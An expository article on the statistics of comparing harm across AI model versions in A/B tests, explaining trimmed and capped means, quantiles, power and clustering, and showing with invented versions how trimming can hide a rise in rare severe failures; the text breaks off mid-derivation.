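# Trimmed Means and Quantiles for Comparing Harm Across AI Model Versions: Small Shifts and Rare Severe Failures

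## What is measured when two model versions are compared for harm

Trimmed means and quantiles summarise a set of numbers while giving the few largest values little or no weight. Online companies use them, and closely related methods, in experiments on customer spending and page-loading times, where a few extreme values can dominate the ordinary average. AI developers face the same problem when they want to know whether a new model version does slightly more harm than the one it replaces. Most chatbot conversations do no harm, a few per cent contain something mildly bad, and a tiny number go very badly wrong. Those few severe failures make the average so noisy that it hides a small rise in harm. Giving them less weight reduces the noise, but it also discounts the conversations that a safety evaluation has most reason to count.

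### The A/B test

Developers usually compare two model versions for harm with an A/B test. They randomly assign each user to the old or new version, let both groups use the product as they like, and have a grader, either a person or another model, judge each conversation. If the grader records only whether a defined harm occurred, developers can compare harm rates, meaning the share of conversations with that harm. If the grader scores how severe the harm was, with zero meaning no harm, they can compare average severity.

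Random assignment matters because harm depends heavily on the user and the topic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had a model grade 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% in software development. If a new version came out in the same month as a wave of users wanting relationship advice, anyone comparing the month before with the month after would blame the model for an increase caused by the change in users.

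Athey, Bickel and colleagues (2021), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, give the standard set-up. Each unit i has two potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) under the new version and Yᵢ(0) under the old, and the experiment reveals only one of them. The estimand, meaning the population quantity that the experimenter is after, is the average effect:

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

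The natural estimator is the difference in means, Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀. Its standard error, roughly the distance from τ that chance alone produces, is

SE = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

where s² is the variance of the outcomes under each version and n the number of observations. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives the z value. By convention analysts call a difference significant when z lies beyond ±1.96, which happens in 5% of comparisons between identical versions.

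Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. To have 80% power for a difference δ, a developer needs about 16σ²/δ² observations per version, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. (The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up.) Because σ is squared, doubling it quadruples the number of observations needed. Athey and colleagues borrow an example from the economists Lewis and Rao, in which customers spend $7 on average with a standard deviation of $75, and an advertisement that adds 35 cents would be highly profitable. Detecting that increase takes 1.4 million customers.

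Athey and colleagues point out that, without additional information, no estimator of the average effect is more efficient than the difference in means. So an analyst who gets a more precise estimate from the same data has either assumed something about how the two distributions differ or is estimating a different quantity. Trimming, capping and comparing quantiles each do one of these, and it often takes some work to tell which.

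### Several conversations from one user

The standard error formula assumes independent observations, but conversations are rarely independent. Most online experiments randomise by user, according to *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021). Experiments on business products often randomise by company account, since colleagues under one contract must have the same features. The grader, however, scores individual conversations. Someone in a personal crisis may have thirty conversations about it in a week, all with the same model version, and these provide much less information than thirty conversations with different people.

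Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018), in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, give the size of the correction for a simple case. If every user has m conversations, and ρ is the correlation between two conversations of the same user, the variance of the mean grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 conversations per user and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the effective sample size is about half the number of conversations. The formula ignores differences in how much real users talk, so Deng and colleagues simulated 1,000 users, some with around two observations each and others with around thirty. The ordinary standard error formula gave 0.0052, but the true standard error was 0.0090. An analyst who underestimated the standard error by this much in an A/B test would find a "significant" difference between identical versions about one time in four, instead of the conventional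 one in twenty.

The remedy is to treat the average per conversation as a ratio, harm per user divided by conversations per user, and to compute its variance from these per-user figures. Statisticians at online companies do this with the delta method, a linear approximation, which gave 0.0091 in the simulation. Economists use a cluster-robust variance estimator. Deng, Lu and Qin (2021), in *The equivalence of the Delta method and the cluster-robust variance estimator*, treat the two methods as separate communities' solutions to the same problem.

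The simulation also tested a mixed-effects model, a common alternative that gives each user a random effect. It estimated the mean at 0.547 when the true value was 0.667, because it averaged over users, counting each one equally. The target was the average over observations, in which heavier users count for more. Harm per conversation and harm per user are both reasonable to measure, but they are different estimands. If harm is concentrated among the heaviest users, one can rise between versions while the other falls, so a developer has to choose one before looking at the data.

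### Where the heavy tail comes from

A yes/no indicator of harm cannot be heavy-tailed. If a share p of conversations is harmful, the indicator's variance is p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/4. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) points out more generally that a variable with fixed limits always has a finite mean and variance, while one without an upper limit may have neither. A developer who compares only harm rates may still need very many conversations to see a rare harm, but no single conversation can change the measured rates by much.

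The price of the indicator is that it drops the size of the harm. Many quantities without an upper limit, such as the damage from earthquakes, follow a power law in the tail:

P(X > x) ≈ c·x^(−α)

A smaller tail index α means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or below, and the mean is also infinite when α is 1 or below. Taleb compares the expected harm from all cases beyond a high threshold K with a cruder figure, K times the probability of exceeding it. As K rises, the ratio of the first to the second approaches 1 under a thin-tailed distribution such as the normal. Under a power law it approaches α/(α − 1), which is 3 for α = 1.5 and almost 8 for α = 1.15. Someone who counts severe failures and assigns each a harm of K can therefore understate the total harm from them several times over.

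Severity scores are the most obvious source of a tail in harm data. Sharma and colleagues rated conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe, but these labels have no tail until someone assigns numbers to them. For distortion of a user's beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild and confirming a delusion is severe. In the same data, Anthropic puts severe distortion of beliefs at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations, and mild cases of the various distortions at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70.

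*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scores severity numerically, though for factual errors rather than harms. Wang put 10,000 questions to 21 models with downloadable weights and had other models score each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (outright fabrication). Wang then used a measure from seismology, b, to describe how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. The number of errors at or above a given severity falls by a factor of 10^b for each point on the scale. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 0.586, but b was 0.655 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.122 for Ministral-14B, so DeepSeek-V3.2's errors declined more slowly toward the severe end of the scale.

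Wang concedes that a scale ending at 4 cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. But if each point stood for ten times as much harm and the scale had no top, b would be exactly the tail index α, both models would have infinite variance, and DeepSeek-V3.2 would also have an infinite mean. Nobody has shown that a point is worth a factor of ten, but the example shows how much a tail's heaviness depends on the grader's scale. The ranking of models by b also changed with the scale. When Wang merged the nine possible scores into five, the new ranking correlated at only 0.16 with the old one. It seems fairly safe to conclude that models with equal error rates can differ in severity, but much less safe to rank models by tail.

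Harm measured in money or injuries has no fixed maximum. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, argues that the largest loss per incident appears to be rising even as incidents per unit of use become rarer, and that losses could become heavy-tailed if developers do little to control the worst risks. The paper gives no fitted tail index, so this is only a judgment about direction. The number of incidents and their severity can also follow different trends. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the monthly number of incidents with self-driving vehicles had stabilised, while the series weighted by severity showed a marginal rise (p = 0.078). The evidence is weak, partly because 96% of the incidents were negligible or minor, which left little variation in severity to weight.

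A tail can also form without severity scores. Even if each conversation is labelled only as harmful or not, a few users can accumulate many harmful conversations, because the number per user has no upper limit. In *Form Without Function* (2026), a study of a social network whose members are AI agents, 10 of 30,528 accounts wrote 20.5% of all toxic, manipulative or malicious items, or about 14,000 each, compared with an average of about 18 for the other accounts. Evidence on human users of chatbots is less direct. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran classifiers for emotional cues, such as affection or signs of dependence, on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. On most of the classifiers, most users triggered a detection in under 1% of their conversations or never, while a few did so in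 more than half. An emotional cue is not a harm, and these were unusually heavy users, but harms that grow out of dependence would presumably be concentrated in the same few people.

Prompts differ even more than people do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that a single output either shows a bad behaviour or doesn't, but each prompt has its own probability of producing it, and much of the risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated such probabilities for 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took its single most likely answer, and to 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. For one request, about making someone feel inferior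 because of their gender, they estimated the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 at 5 in a trillion. An innocent rewording raised it to 1.5 in a thousand. A chance of 5 in a trillion is too small to measure by asking the model repeatedly, so they sampled a deliberately corrupted copy of the model and reweighted the results. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but an increase of several orders of magnitude is hard to attribute to estimation error alone.

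An A/B test of harm rates still works when failure probability varies widely between prompts, as long as each conversation draws its prompt independently. Each outcome is then a yes or a no with one overall probability p, and its variance is p(1 − p). Problems arise when prompts repeat, either because thousands of users paste in the same text or because the developer tests a fixed list. If 999 prompts on a list of 1,000 have a failure probability of one in a million and the other has a probability of 0.1, that one prompt supplies 99% of the average, so the result depends almost entirely on whether it was included.

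### The estimators

Sorting the severity scores of one model version in ascending order gives x(1) ≤ x(2) ≤ … ≤ x(n). Every method for handling the tail starts from this ordered list.

| Quantity | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (x(1) + … + x(n)) / n | average harm over all conversations |
| Trimmed mean | (x(1) + … + x(n−k)) / (n − k) | average harm after dropping the k worst |
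| Capped (winsorized) mean | (1/n) Σ min(xᵢ, c) | average harm when no score counts for more than c |
| Quantile | Q(u) = x(⌈un⌉) | the score that a share u of conversations does not exceed |
| Tail average (CVaR) | (x(n−k+1) + … + x(n)) / k | average harm in the k worst |

Here ⌈un⌉ is un rounded up to a whole number. Textbooks often trim at both ends, but the low end of harm data consists of harmless conversations, so the table trims only the top. In *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data*, Wang and Burke (2019), who worked on experiments at the online marketplace eBay, preferred capping because they thought trimming "goes too far" by removing observations entirely. Under a cap, an extreme case still counts as a bad case, but how far it exceeds the cap no longer matters.

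To compare two versions, the analyst computes the same quantity for each and subtracts. For quantiles, the result is the quantile treatment effect, Δ(u) = Q₁(u) − Q₀(u), where 1 is the new version and 0 is the old. Athey and colleagues express the whole family of comparisons as weighted averages of Δ(u) over all u between 0 and 1. Equal weights give the difference in means. Capping at a chosen quantile keeps equal weights up to that point and moves all the remaining weight onto the cut-off. By the same logic, trimming puts no weight beyond the cut-off, and the tail average puts weight only there.

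If the new version shifted every quantile by the same amount, all these weightings would give the same answer on average, and the analyst could choose the most precise. Athey and colleagues build their main estimator on that assumption. Harm data violate it because most conversations score zero under both versions. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of real conversations with five chatbots, between 3.0% and 5.8% contained a toxic response, depending on the detector. For the other 94% or more, Δ(u) is zero whatever the new version does in the toxic ones. A change in harm therefore appears in a narrow band of quantiles at the top, and the weights determine which part of that band counts.

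With a harm rate of 2%, the median is zero, and so is every quantile up to the 98th percentile. Trimming the worst 5%, a common amount in other fields, leaves an average of zero for both versions. Wang and Burke found the same pattern in spending, since most people in an experiment buy nothing. They modelled spending as a lump of customers at zero, a body of moderate purchases, and a power-law tail with an estimated tail index between 1 and 2. The top 1% of buyers accounted for 28% of the spending.

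### Three invented versions

Harm data can be divided into the same three parts. Suppose a developer runs version A of a model and is considering replacing it with B or C. It collects one million conversations per version, each from a different user so that they can be treated as independent. A harmless conversation scores 0, a minor harm 1 and a severe failure 1,000. A severe failure is any conversation that scores above a threshold the developer set before collecting the data. Here, any threshold from 1 up to but not including 1,000 identifies the same conversations.

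| Version | Harmless (0) | Minor harms (1) | Severe failures (1,000) | Harm rate | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 980,000 | 19,900 | 100 | 2.00% | 0.1199 |
| B | 980,895 | 18,905 | 200 | 1.91% | 0.2189 |
| C | 979,005 | 20,895 | 100 | 2.10% | 0.1209 |

Version C has 5% more minor harms than A and the same number of severe failures. It represents the small, broad deterioration that a developer would like to catch early. Version B has 5% fewer minor harms than A but twice as many severe failures, so it has the lowest harm rate of the three and by far the highest mean severity. Under version A, severe failures make up one conversation in 10,000 and contribute 83% of the mean. In this respect the tail acts like a heavy one, although it is not strictly heavy because the scores stop at 1,000.

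That 83% depends on the weight of 1,000, which is a value judgment that one severe failure is as bad as a thousand minor harms. On the scale of Sharma and colleagues, the developer would have to judge how many uncorrected statistics are as bad as one confirmed delusion, and more data won't answer that. Version C has a higher mean than A at any positive weight, but version B has a higher mean than A only if a severe failure counts for more than 9.95 minor harms. Below that, B is an improvement. Few people would set the weight below ten, but the developer should choose it before the results are in.

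## How trimming and capping make small shifts visible

Version C produces 5% more minor harms than version A, but an A/B test with a million conversations per version has almost no chance of revealing this in the average severity. The two averages differ by 0.000995. Under either version the scores have a standard deviation of 10, so the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(10²/1,000,000 + 10²/1,000,000) ≈ 0.0141

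and z is 0.07. By the rule of 16σ²/δ², the developer would need about 1.6 billion conversations per version for 80% power. Lewis and Rao's advertiser needed 1.4 million customers to detect an effect of about 0.005 standard deviations. The effect here is almost fifty times smaller.

Nearly all the noise comes from the severe failures. Each version has about 100 of them in a million conversations, give or take 10 by chance, so even identical versions would often differ by 10 or 15. A severe failure counts as much as 1,000 minor harms, so Version C's 995 additional minor harms count slightly less than one severe failure.

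Capping removes this noise by limiting how much one conversation can count:

| Cap on the severity score | Standard deviation | z for A against C | Conversations per version for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 5.0 | 320,000 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 4.1 | 480,000 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 16 million |
| 1,000 (no cap) | 10 | 0.07 | 1.6 billion |

The difference between the averages is 0.000995 in every row because A and C have the same number of severe failures, so only the noise differs between rows. A cap of 1 turns these scores into a yes/no indicator, so the developer compares harm rates of 2.00% and 2.10%. A cap of 10 loses little precision and still counts a severe failure as ten minor harms.

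Trimming works equally well here. Dropping the 1,000 worst conversations of each version removes all the severe failures and 900 minor harms, and z is again 5.0.

### False alarms on skewed data

Extreme cases also distort the rate of false alarms. The usual test assumes that z follows a normal distribution, so identical versions should produce a significant rise 2.5% of the time and a significant fall equally often. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Normality*, checked this on data from a large online platform where 5–10% of users published 60–70% of the videos. They drew both groups from the same records, so any difference was due to chance. With 9,000 users, and five times as many in the treatment group as in the control group, the test wrongly found the treatment group higher in 5.0% of comparisons and lower in 1.2%. The total, 6.2%, is close to the expected 5%, so someone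 who checked only the total would miss the imbalance.

The direction of the error depends on which group is smaller. A small sample of skewed data often contains no extreme cases, which makes both its average and its estimated standard error too low. Its average then looks significantly lower than the other group's. When developers release a new version to a small share of users first, as they often do, the test will too often show the new version as less harmful and too rarely as more harmful.

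For two groups with the same distribution, the formulas of Gong and colleagues reduce to a simple expression for how far each false-alarm rate moves from 2.5%:

deviation ≈ 0.085 · γ(1 − r)/√(Nr)

Here γ is the skewness of the outcome, N is the total number of observations, and r is the size of the new version's group divided by the size of the old version's. For video publishing, γ was about 15, and with r = 5 the deviation falls to one percentage point at about 51,000 users. A refined formula that also accounts for tail heaviness gives 35,042 users, which agreed well with their simulations. They found that reliable tests of some of the platform's other measures need hundreds of millions of observations.

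The severity scores of version A have a skewness of about 100. If the new version received 10% of the traffic, the developer would need roughly 5 million conversations before each false-alarm rate came within a percentage point of 2.5%. Capping the scores at 1 lowers the skewness to about 7 and the number of conversations needed to roughly 24,000. Making the groups equal in size is even simpler, since the expression is zero when r = 1. Gong and colleagues also propose correcting the p-value using the estimated skewness and tail heaviness. With 9,000 users, this brought the two false-alarm rates to 4.1% and 2.5%. The correction makes the false-alarm rates more accurate, but it can't make a shift like version C's easier to detect.

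### The variance of a trimmed mean

An analyst who trims can't simply delete the worst conversations and run an ordinary test on the rest. The position of the cut-off depends on the sample, and the ordinary standard error leaves out that source of chance variation. Suppose the analyst drops the top share β of the scores, and q is the quantile where the cut falls. In large samples the variance of the trimmed mean is approximately

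Var[min(X, q)] / (n(1 − β)²)

This is the one-sided version of a formula that Athey and colleagues give for trimming at both ends. The variance in the numerator is calculated from the capped scores, so the dropped conversations still count, each at the cut-off value.

If the developer dropped the worst 1% of conversations under A and C and used the ordinary formula on the remainder, z would be 6.9 instead of the correct 5.0. The same procedure would raise a false alarm in about 16% of comparisons between identical copies of version A.

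Yuen's t-test, published by Karen Yuen in 1974, compares two trimmed means using the correct formula. In *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests*, Charette and Boudreault (2025) tried it on simulated data similar to what they see at the e-commerce company Shopify. They gave each group 100,000 customers with an average outcome of 5 and a standard deviation of 1,000, raised one group's average by 0.25, and ran the simulation 50,000 times. When outcomes followed a lognormal distribution, which is strongly skewed to the right, the ordinary t-test detected the increase in 4.5% of runs, while Yuen's test, after dropping 1% at each end, detected it in 65%. When 90% of customers had an outcome of zero, the ordinary test detected it in 3.9% of runs and Yuen's test in 29%.

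Trimming achieved this even though it shrank the difference between the lognormal groups from 0.25 to 0.066, because it shrank the standard error much more, from 1.5 to 0.028. Yuen's test also had a false alarm rate closer to the intended 5%. It raised false alarms in 4.8% of comparisons between identical lognormal groups, against 3.1% for the ordinary test. The two tests performed almost identically on normally distributed data, so a company loses little by trimming 1% when it turns out to be unnecessary.

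### Choosing how much to trim

In 1971 the statistician Louis Jaeckel proposed estimating the variance of the trimmed mean for a range of trimming shares and picking the share with the smallest estimate. This is safe for a symmetric distribution, because trimming equally at both ends does not move the centre. Jaeckel proved that in large samples the rule does as well as if the analyst had known the distribution in advance, provided that the distribution has a normal middle and exponential tails. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico point out in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) that the theory of such adaptive rules generally requires symmetry.

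Harm data are anything but symmetric. Athey and colleagues get around this by trimming the difference between two groups, with separate shares α at the bottom and β at the top:

τ(α, β) = 1/(1 − α − β) · ∫ Δ(u) du, with u running from α to 1 − β

If the new version shifts every quantile by the same amount, this average equals the true effect for any α and β, even when the distributions are skewed, so we can choose α and β solely for precision. For harm data, α would be zero.

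Athey and colleagues tested the idea by simulating experiments with 10,000 observations per group and no treatment effect, 10,001 times for each kind of data. They used normal data and data from two heavier-tailed distributions: the double exponential, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails, and the Cauchy, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. They also drew samples from 170,239 house sales in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, and trimmed or capped those only at the top. They chose the cut-offs for trimming and capping with a rule of Jaeckel's type. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimates, so smaller is better.

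| Data | Difference in means | Difference in medians | Trimmed means | Capped means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Double exponential | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| Cauchy | 127 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| House prices | $1,871 | $1,259 | $989 | $1,114 |

On house prices, trimming made the estimate as precise as an ordinary difference in means with 3.6 times as many sales, even though the original researchers had already dropped every sale above $1 million. When Athey and colleagues took logarithms of the prices, which brings the highest prices closer to the rest, the trimmed means were no more precise than the ordinary ones. How much a developer gains from trimming will likewise depend on how the scores on its severity scale are spaced.

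Capping did worse than trimming on all the heavy-tailed data. A capped mean counts every value beyond the cut-off as equal to the cut-off, so when the analyst estimates the cut-off from a tail with few data points, any error in that estimate carries into the mean. A cap that the developer fixes in advance on the severity scale doesn't have this estimation error.

The simulated conditions suited trimming in one respect. The method relies on the treatment shifting every quantile by the same amount, and this held exactly because the treatment had no effect, so every shift was zero.

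Jaeckel's rule, which picks the trimming share with the smallest variance, also fails on data that are mostly zeros. Trimming more than the harm rate leaves only zeros, which have no variance, so the rule will pick a useless estimate. Charette and Boudreault suggest trimming 0.1% or 1%, or using simulations to find the smallest share that gives enough power.

For A against C, trimming any share between 0.01% and 2%, except very close to those limits, gives a z of 5.0. Suppose the developer trims exactly 0.01%, or 100 conversations, and version A happens to have 110 severe failures instead of 100. The ten left in the sample raise the average by 0.01, ten times the difference between A and C. The statistician Stephen Stigler showed in 1973 that a trimmed mean need not follow a normal distribution even in very large samples. The cause is a cut-off that falls in a gap between scores, as it does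 here.

### Dropping a few observations or a fixed share

Statisticians also use trimming to estimate the ordinary mean, which includes the tail. This requires trimming far less than 1% and comes with a different kind of guarantee.

*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) describes a weakness of the ordinary average. Let δ be the probability of error that an analyst will accept. If the data are normal, the average of n observations lies within about σ√(2 log(2/δ)/n) of the true mean, except with probability δ. If the analyst knows only that the variance is finite, the best general guarantee for the average is σ/√(nδ). The two are not far apart at δ = 5%, but the general guarantee is eight times wider at δ = 0.1% and almost 200 times wider at one in a million.

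Oliveira and colleagues prove that, for any distribution with finite variance, a trimmed mean has an error bound like the one for normally distributed data. The analyst only has to drop about log(4/δ) observations at each end, where δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. That is 5 observations for δ = 5%, 9 for 0.1% and 16 for one in a million, whether the sample has ten thousand observations or a billion.

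A variant that Lugosi and Mendelson analyse shows why so few are enough. They use half the data to set cut-offs and average the other half, replacing any values beyond the cut-offs with the cut-offs themselves. Let β be the share beyond the cut-off and L = log(1/δ), and ignore constants:

- The values beyond the cut-off contribute at most σ√β to the mean, so capping them causes a bias of at most that size.
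- No value after capping lies further than σ/√β from the mean, because a finite variance limits how far out the cut-off can be.
- A standard inequality for averages of bounded variables then limits the chance error to σ√(L/n) + σL/(n√β).

With β = L/n, each of these terms becomes σ√(L/n), which is the normal-type error. A smaller β would keep values large enough to distort the average, and a larger β would increase the bias.

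If the trimmed share is fixed, at 1% or 5% for example, the bound on the bias stays at σ√β however large the sample. The mean severity under version A is 0.1199. Trimming the worst 1% lowers it to about 0.010, and adding more conversations won't bring it closer to 0.1199. Dropping the five worst conversations out of a million gives about 0.115, and dropping five out of 100 million gives 0.1199 to four decimal places. So the theorem of Oliveira and colleagues doesn't justify trimming 1% when the aim is to measure total harm.

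Dropping five conversations from each version doesn't help to detect version C either. About 95 severe failures remain in each version, with nearly all of their noise, and z stays at 0.07. A better estimator of the mean wouldn't solve this. Lugosi and Mendelson reproduce a proof that, for any estimator, some distribution with standard deviation σ makes the error exceed σ√(log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least δ. For σ = 10, a million conversations and δ = 5%, this bound is 0.017, about 17 times the difference between A and C. The proof compares two populations that differ only in an extreme value so rare that samples from both often contain none of it. No calculation on such samples can tell the populations apart, and a developer comparing severe failures is in much the same position. The capped comparison needs only 320,000 conversations instead of 1.6 billion because it no longer measures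 total harm.

The guarantees also have practical limits. At δ = 5%, the most general theorem bounds the error by about 41σ/√n, compared with 1.96σ/√n for normal data. Oliveira and colleagues bring the constants close to the normal ones and obtain confidence intervals of nearly the usual length, but they need a large enough sample and an assumption slightly stronger than finite variance. They also cover infinite variance, where the error shrinks more slowly as the sample grows. If the data have a finite moment of order 1.5 but no finite variance, halving the error can take eight times as many observations instead of four.

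Their results extend to data in which someone has replaced a share ε of the observations with arbitrary values. The analyst then drops a further share ε of the observations at each end. In harm data, the likely source of such values is a grader that scores harmless conversations as severe failures. If it did so once in 10,000 conversations, version A would have as many false severe failures as real ones, and trimming enough to remove the false ones would remove the real ones too.

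### How companies choose their cut-offs

Companies often begin by reducing the noise they can predict. One method, CUPED, uses each customer's behaviour before the experiment to adjust the comparison without changing the estimand. In Charette and Boudreault's lognormal simulations, adjusting for even a closely related earlier measurement raised the power of the ordinary test only from 4.4% to 6.5%. Combining the adjustment with trimming gave a power of 99%. Another method is blocking, which sorts users into similar groups and randomises within each. In the simulations in *On the Benefit of Blocking for Online Experiments with Skewed Data* (2026), blocking removed only about 6% of the variance. Past conversations probably predict severe failures even less well, since most users will never have experienced such a failure.

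At eBay, Wang and Burke ran a thousand comparisons between random groups of two million customers each, who all had the same experience. The estimated change in spending had a standard deviation of 3.75%, so an experiment of that size could reliably detect only changes of about 7.5% or more. Most of what eBay changed had a much smaller effect. The product teams considered this detection limit impractical, and eBay turned to capping.

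Wang and Burke chose the cap that minimised the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. They fitted a model of customer spending, simulated experiments from it, and tried caps between the 95th and 99.9th percentiles. The best cap rose with the sample size, because a larger sample reduces the variance but not the bias. It also rose with the size of the true effect. They therefore proposed a table of caps for different sample sizes and expected effects, using eBay's past experiments to keep the expected effects realistic. In simulations with a true increase of 0.5%, capping reduced the mean squared error by a factor of several hundred or more, although the capped estimates were too low by about 0.2 percentage points on average.

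Their most useful warning is against computing a separate cap for each group. When they capped each group at its own 99th percentile, 79 of 500 comparisons between identical groups were significant at the 10% level, although they expected about 50. With one cap computed from both groups together, 46 were significant. They suspected that the separate caps varied too much by chance, and found pairs as far apart as $947 and $1,069.

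Chao, Hu and Huang (2026), in *Separate versus Pooled Winsorization in Difference-in-Differences*, instead favor separate caps for comparisons without random assignment, where the analyst compares the change over time in one group with the change in another. If the groups start from different levels, a shared cap affects them unequally and can bias the result. Separate caps avoid this under certain conditions. The two findings are compatible because random assignment gives both groups of an A/B test nearly the same distribution. A shared cap therefore does little harm there, while separate caps raise false alarms if the standard error ignores the uncertainty in the caps.

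Chao and colleagues also reanalysed a study of complaints against investment advisers in the United States after a reform moved oversight of mid-sized firms from the federal regulator to the states. Without capping, complaints per 100 advisers rose by 0.137 (p = 0.18). With shared cut-offs at the 1st and 99th percentiles, the rise was 0.055 (p = 0.03), and with separate ones it was 0.047 (p = 0.06). The significance of the increase depended on a choice that many readers would take for routine data cleaning. A developer can avoid this choice by setting the cap at a fixed severity score before the test, for instance at ten minor harms.

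The most direct evidence that capping improves estimates of the real average effect comes from 699 experiments on Amazon's supply chain, which Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2021) analyzed in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data*. Nobody knows the true effects, so they split each experiment in two, applied an estimator to one part, and compared the result with the plain difference in means in the other. That difference is unbiased, and its noise adds the same expected amount to every estimator's squared error, so better estimators should have lower average squared error over many experiments.

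Capping at the 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles performed much better than the plain difference in means (t ≈ 28), which did worse than every alternative in the main comparison. The best method combined capping with an adjustment for earlier outcomes and lower weights for products with high expected values.

This is strong evidence about supply-chain changes, but it applies only partly to harm. To combine the experiments, Tripuraneni and colleagues gave each one a score between −1 and 1 for how much better one estimator did than the other. An experiment in which capping missed an enormous effect could therefore count against capping by at most 1. That limit may be reasonable for a company making hundreds of small decisions, but it is much less reasonable if a single bad release could do more damage than all the others together.

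*Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. Its cap, at the 99.999th percentile, usually affects fewer than five users per experiment and is mainly a guard against data errors. Most of the noise reduction comes from giving the heaviest spenders less weight. Experimenters see the adjusted and raw results side by side, and if the two differ in direction, the effect may lie in the tail. The paper advises against using the adjusted result for changes aimed at heavy spenders.

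### The constant-shift assumption

The efficiency gains in Athey and colleagues' simulations depend on a constant shift, Δ(u) = τ for all u between 0 and 1. If typical outcomes rise by τ, then so do the most extreme ones, so the analyst can estimate the average effect from the middle of the distribution and ignore the noisy tails without losing any information about it. This assumption makes the average effect easy to estimate even for Cauchy data, where it otherwise could not be estimated at all.

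A constant shift is plausible for some outcomes, such as page load times, where a change to a website might add about 50 milliseconds to every load, fast or slow. It doesn't fit harm data, because many of the values are zero. For A and C, Δ(u) is 1 when u is between 0.979005 and 0.98, and zero everywhere else.

Capping still gave the right answer for A and C, because it needs a weaker condition. Any mean splits into a part below the cap c and a part above it:

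E[X] = E[min(X, c)] + E[max(X − c, 0)]

The capped comparison measures the change in the first term, which equals the change in mean severity exactly when the second term is the same under both versions. This holds for A and C but not for A and B, where the number of severe failures doubles.

A developer with real data would not know in advance which case applied, and the data might not show it. With a cap of 1 and a million conversations per version, the standard error of the change in the second term is 0.0141, about fourteen times the difference between A and C. Severe failures could become somewhat more frequent, enough to outweigh all the minor harm that version C adds, and the test would be very unlikely to detect the increase.

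## What trimming discards when the harm lies in the tail

Version B has 5% fewer minor harms than version A but twice as many severe failures, which makes its mean severity 83% higher. A developer who compares them with the estimators that worked so well for version C may conclude, with great confidence, that B is safer. These are the results with a million conversations per version:

| Estimator | Version A | Version B | z for B minus A |
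|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, no cap | 0.1199 | 0.2189 | 5.7 |
| Mean, capped at 100 | 0.0299 | 0.0389 | 5.2 |
| Mean, capped at 10 | 0.0209 | 0.0209 | 0.0 |
| Mean, capped at 1 | 0.0200 | 0.0191 | −4.6 |
| Mean after trimming the worst 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0092 | −4.6 |
| Mean after trimming the worst 2% | 0 | 0 | none |

Trimming 1% removes the worst 10,000 conversations of each version, including every severe failure. That leaves 10,000 minor harms under A and 9,105 under B, so B looks better. Trimming 2% or more removes all the harm from both versions.

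These calculations are correct. As Charette and Boudreault note, the trimmed mean of a sample estimates the trimmed mean of the population, and B's population does have the lower trimmed mean. More data would only make the developer more confident. With 10 million conversations per version, z would be about −14. The error is to treat the result as a measure of total harm. Trimming a fixed share changes the estimand, and the old and new estimands can rank two versions in opposite orders.

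The ordinary difference in means easily detects version B, although it could not detect version C. B has 100 more severe failures than A, and chance alone moves that difference by only about 17. So trimming removes as noise the conversations that reveal B's problem.

A cap of 10 seemed a sensible compromise for comparing A and C, but it shows no difference between A and B. It counts a severe failure as ten minor harms, and B is worse than A only if a severe failure counts as more than 9.95 minor harms. Setting a cap on these scores therefore also means deciding how bad a severe failure is.

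Charette and Boudreault mention that statisticians commonly prefer trimmed means because they have more power and because they fall closer to the mode, or most common value, of a skewed distribution. The second reason makes sense for describing a typical customer. In harm data, however, the most common value is zero, so a result closer to the mode is closer to no harm.

### How much harm the worst cases hold

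With a power-law tail, we can calculate how much of the total a given trimming share removes. Suppose for the moment that every conversation has a severity score of at least m, and that P(X > x) = (m/x)^α with α above 1. A share v of conversations then scores above m·v^(−1/α). To get the harm in the worst share q, integrate over v from 0 to q:

∫ m·v^(−1/α) dv = m·q^(1−1/α) / (1 − 1/α)

Setting q = 1 gives the mean. Dividing the first result by the second leaves the share of all harm that the worst q of conversations holds:

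share = q^(1−1/α)

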